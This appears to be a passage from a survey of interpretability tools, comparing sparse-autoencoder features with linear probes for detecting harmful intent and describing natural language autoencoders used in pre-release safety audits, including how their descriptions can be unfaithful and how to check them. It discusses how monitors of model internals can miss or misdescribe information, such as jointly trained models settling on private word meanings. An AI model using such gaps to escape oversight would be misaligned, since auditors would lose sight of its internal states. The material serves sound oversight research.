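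Classifiers trained on SAE features often do no better than classifiers trained on raw activations. In the comparison by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, classifiers on TopK SAE codes were slightly less accurate. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much larger comparison on 113 datasets. They looked for conditions in which an SAE ought to help: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. With few examples, for instance, picking a ready-made feature could be safer than fitting thousands of weights. But adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions.

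In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. A single SAE feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had probably discarded some of the information about harmful intent, since this probe could use every direction in the reconstruction.

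Companies that use these methods in products have had the same problem. In the interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discuss why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

Defenders of dictionaries reply that these are the wrong tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe can only detect a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" active on journal citations because the dictionary already contained it. Nobody would have trained a probe for that concept and run it on citations. The reply is sound, but it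 narrows what a dictionary is for, because once a researcher has found a concept, a probe trained on examples of it will usually detect it better.

A probe reads the real model's activations, but it can still be unfaithful because it can detect information that the model never uses. If every harmful prompt in the training data is also rude, a probe may learn to detect rudeness and still score perfectly on similar data. To find out whether the model uses the direction w, a researcher has to change the activation along w and observe the output. This adds the same kind of checking work that a transcoder graph requires.

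### Descriptions instead of features

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also costs a lot once and little per query, but its answers are sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic, and Slava Chalnev developed the same idea independently. An NLA consists of two language models:

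1. The activation verbalizer receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it.
2. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes training the pair of models on many activations from ordinary text. The pair is scored on how similar the reconstruction is to the original activation, and nobody supplies correct descriptions. The descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions inaccurate at first, but both improve with training.

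The structure is the same as in an SAE, with a short passage of text in place of the list of feature values. This makes training harder, because gradients can't pass back directly through a choice of words as they can through a list of numbers. Such systems are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer generates different descriptions and training favours those that lead to good reconstructions.

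An NLA takes far more computation per activation than an SAE. If the verbalizer is as large as Gemma-2-2B and writes 100 tokens, one description takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly 7,000 times as many as an SAE encoder with 16,384 features. Describing one layer's activations at all 50 tokens of a prompt takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations, but this is only 2% of the computation for an attribution graph. A person can also read a one-paragraph description in a minute, whereas reading a graph takes an hour or more.

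The computation needed for training is harder to estimate. With a reconstructor half the size of the verbalizer, writing one description and updating both models takes about 3 × 10¹² operations. At that rate, training on 130 million activations would use as much computation as the CLT for Gemma-2-2B. Trying several descriptions of each activation would multiply the computation. As with dictionaries, one training run can serve many users. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a collaboration between Neuronpedia and Anthropic on the method.

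NLAs suit open-ended questions because a researcher needs neither a list of concepts nor labels for features. Anthropic uses them in the safety tests it runs before releasing a model, to look for things that Claude represents internally but leaves out of its answers. Auditors often don't know what to look for, so a probe is of little use, and reading hundreds of feature labels is slow.

An NLA describes what one activation contains, but not how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. Its descriptions are also harder to count and compare than features. A researcher can search a million prompts for feature 6,510, but the verbalizer may describe the same concept in different words each time.

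### A good reconstruction from a wrong description

The training score compares two activations, so it tests the description only indirectly, which raises the same doubt about faithfulness as with transcoders. A description can score well and still contain false claims, for at least three reasons.

A description can contain claims that contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. Suppose a description states that the text is a recipe and that the user is testing the model. If the reconstruction has a similarity of 0.90 to the original with both claims and 0.89 without the second, training provides little incentive to remove the second claim. A reader can't tell from the wording which claim the reconstruction depends on.

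The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, so they could come to use a word in an unusual sense. If "recipe" always stood for a numbered list, for example, the reconstruction would still be accurate, but the text would mislead the reader.

A verbalizer's false claim can improve the reconstruction if the claim correlates with what the activation represents. Suppose prompts that test the model are usually formal in style. The verbalizer may write "a test" when the activation represents only the formal style, and the reconstructor, having learned the same correlation, will add the direction for formal style. The hypothetical transcoder that recognised French by its accents has the same fault.

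Implausible descriptions aren't easy to dismiss either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. This description is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but the model might represent something about dogs at that point, so the researchers avoid calling it false.

Each fault needs a different check. Deleting one claim at a time and reconstructing again exposes idle claims. Having another language model paraphrase the description helps detect private meanings, because an ordinary paraphrase should preserve the score only if the words have their ordinary senses. Correlated claims require experiments on the original model. A researcher can take the difference between the reconstructions with and without "a test", subtract it from the model's activation, and see whether the model then behaves as it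 does in ordinary use. If the verbalizer also writes "a test" for formal prompts that are not tests, it is probably describing the style.
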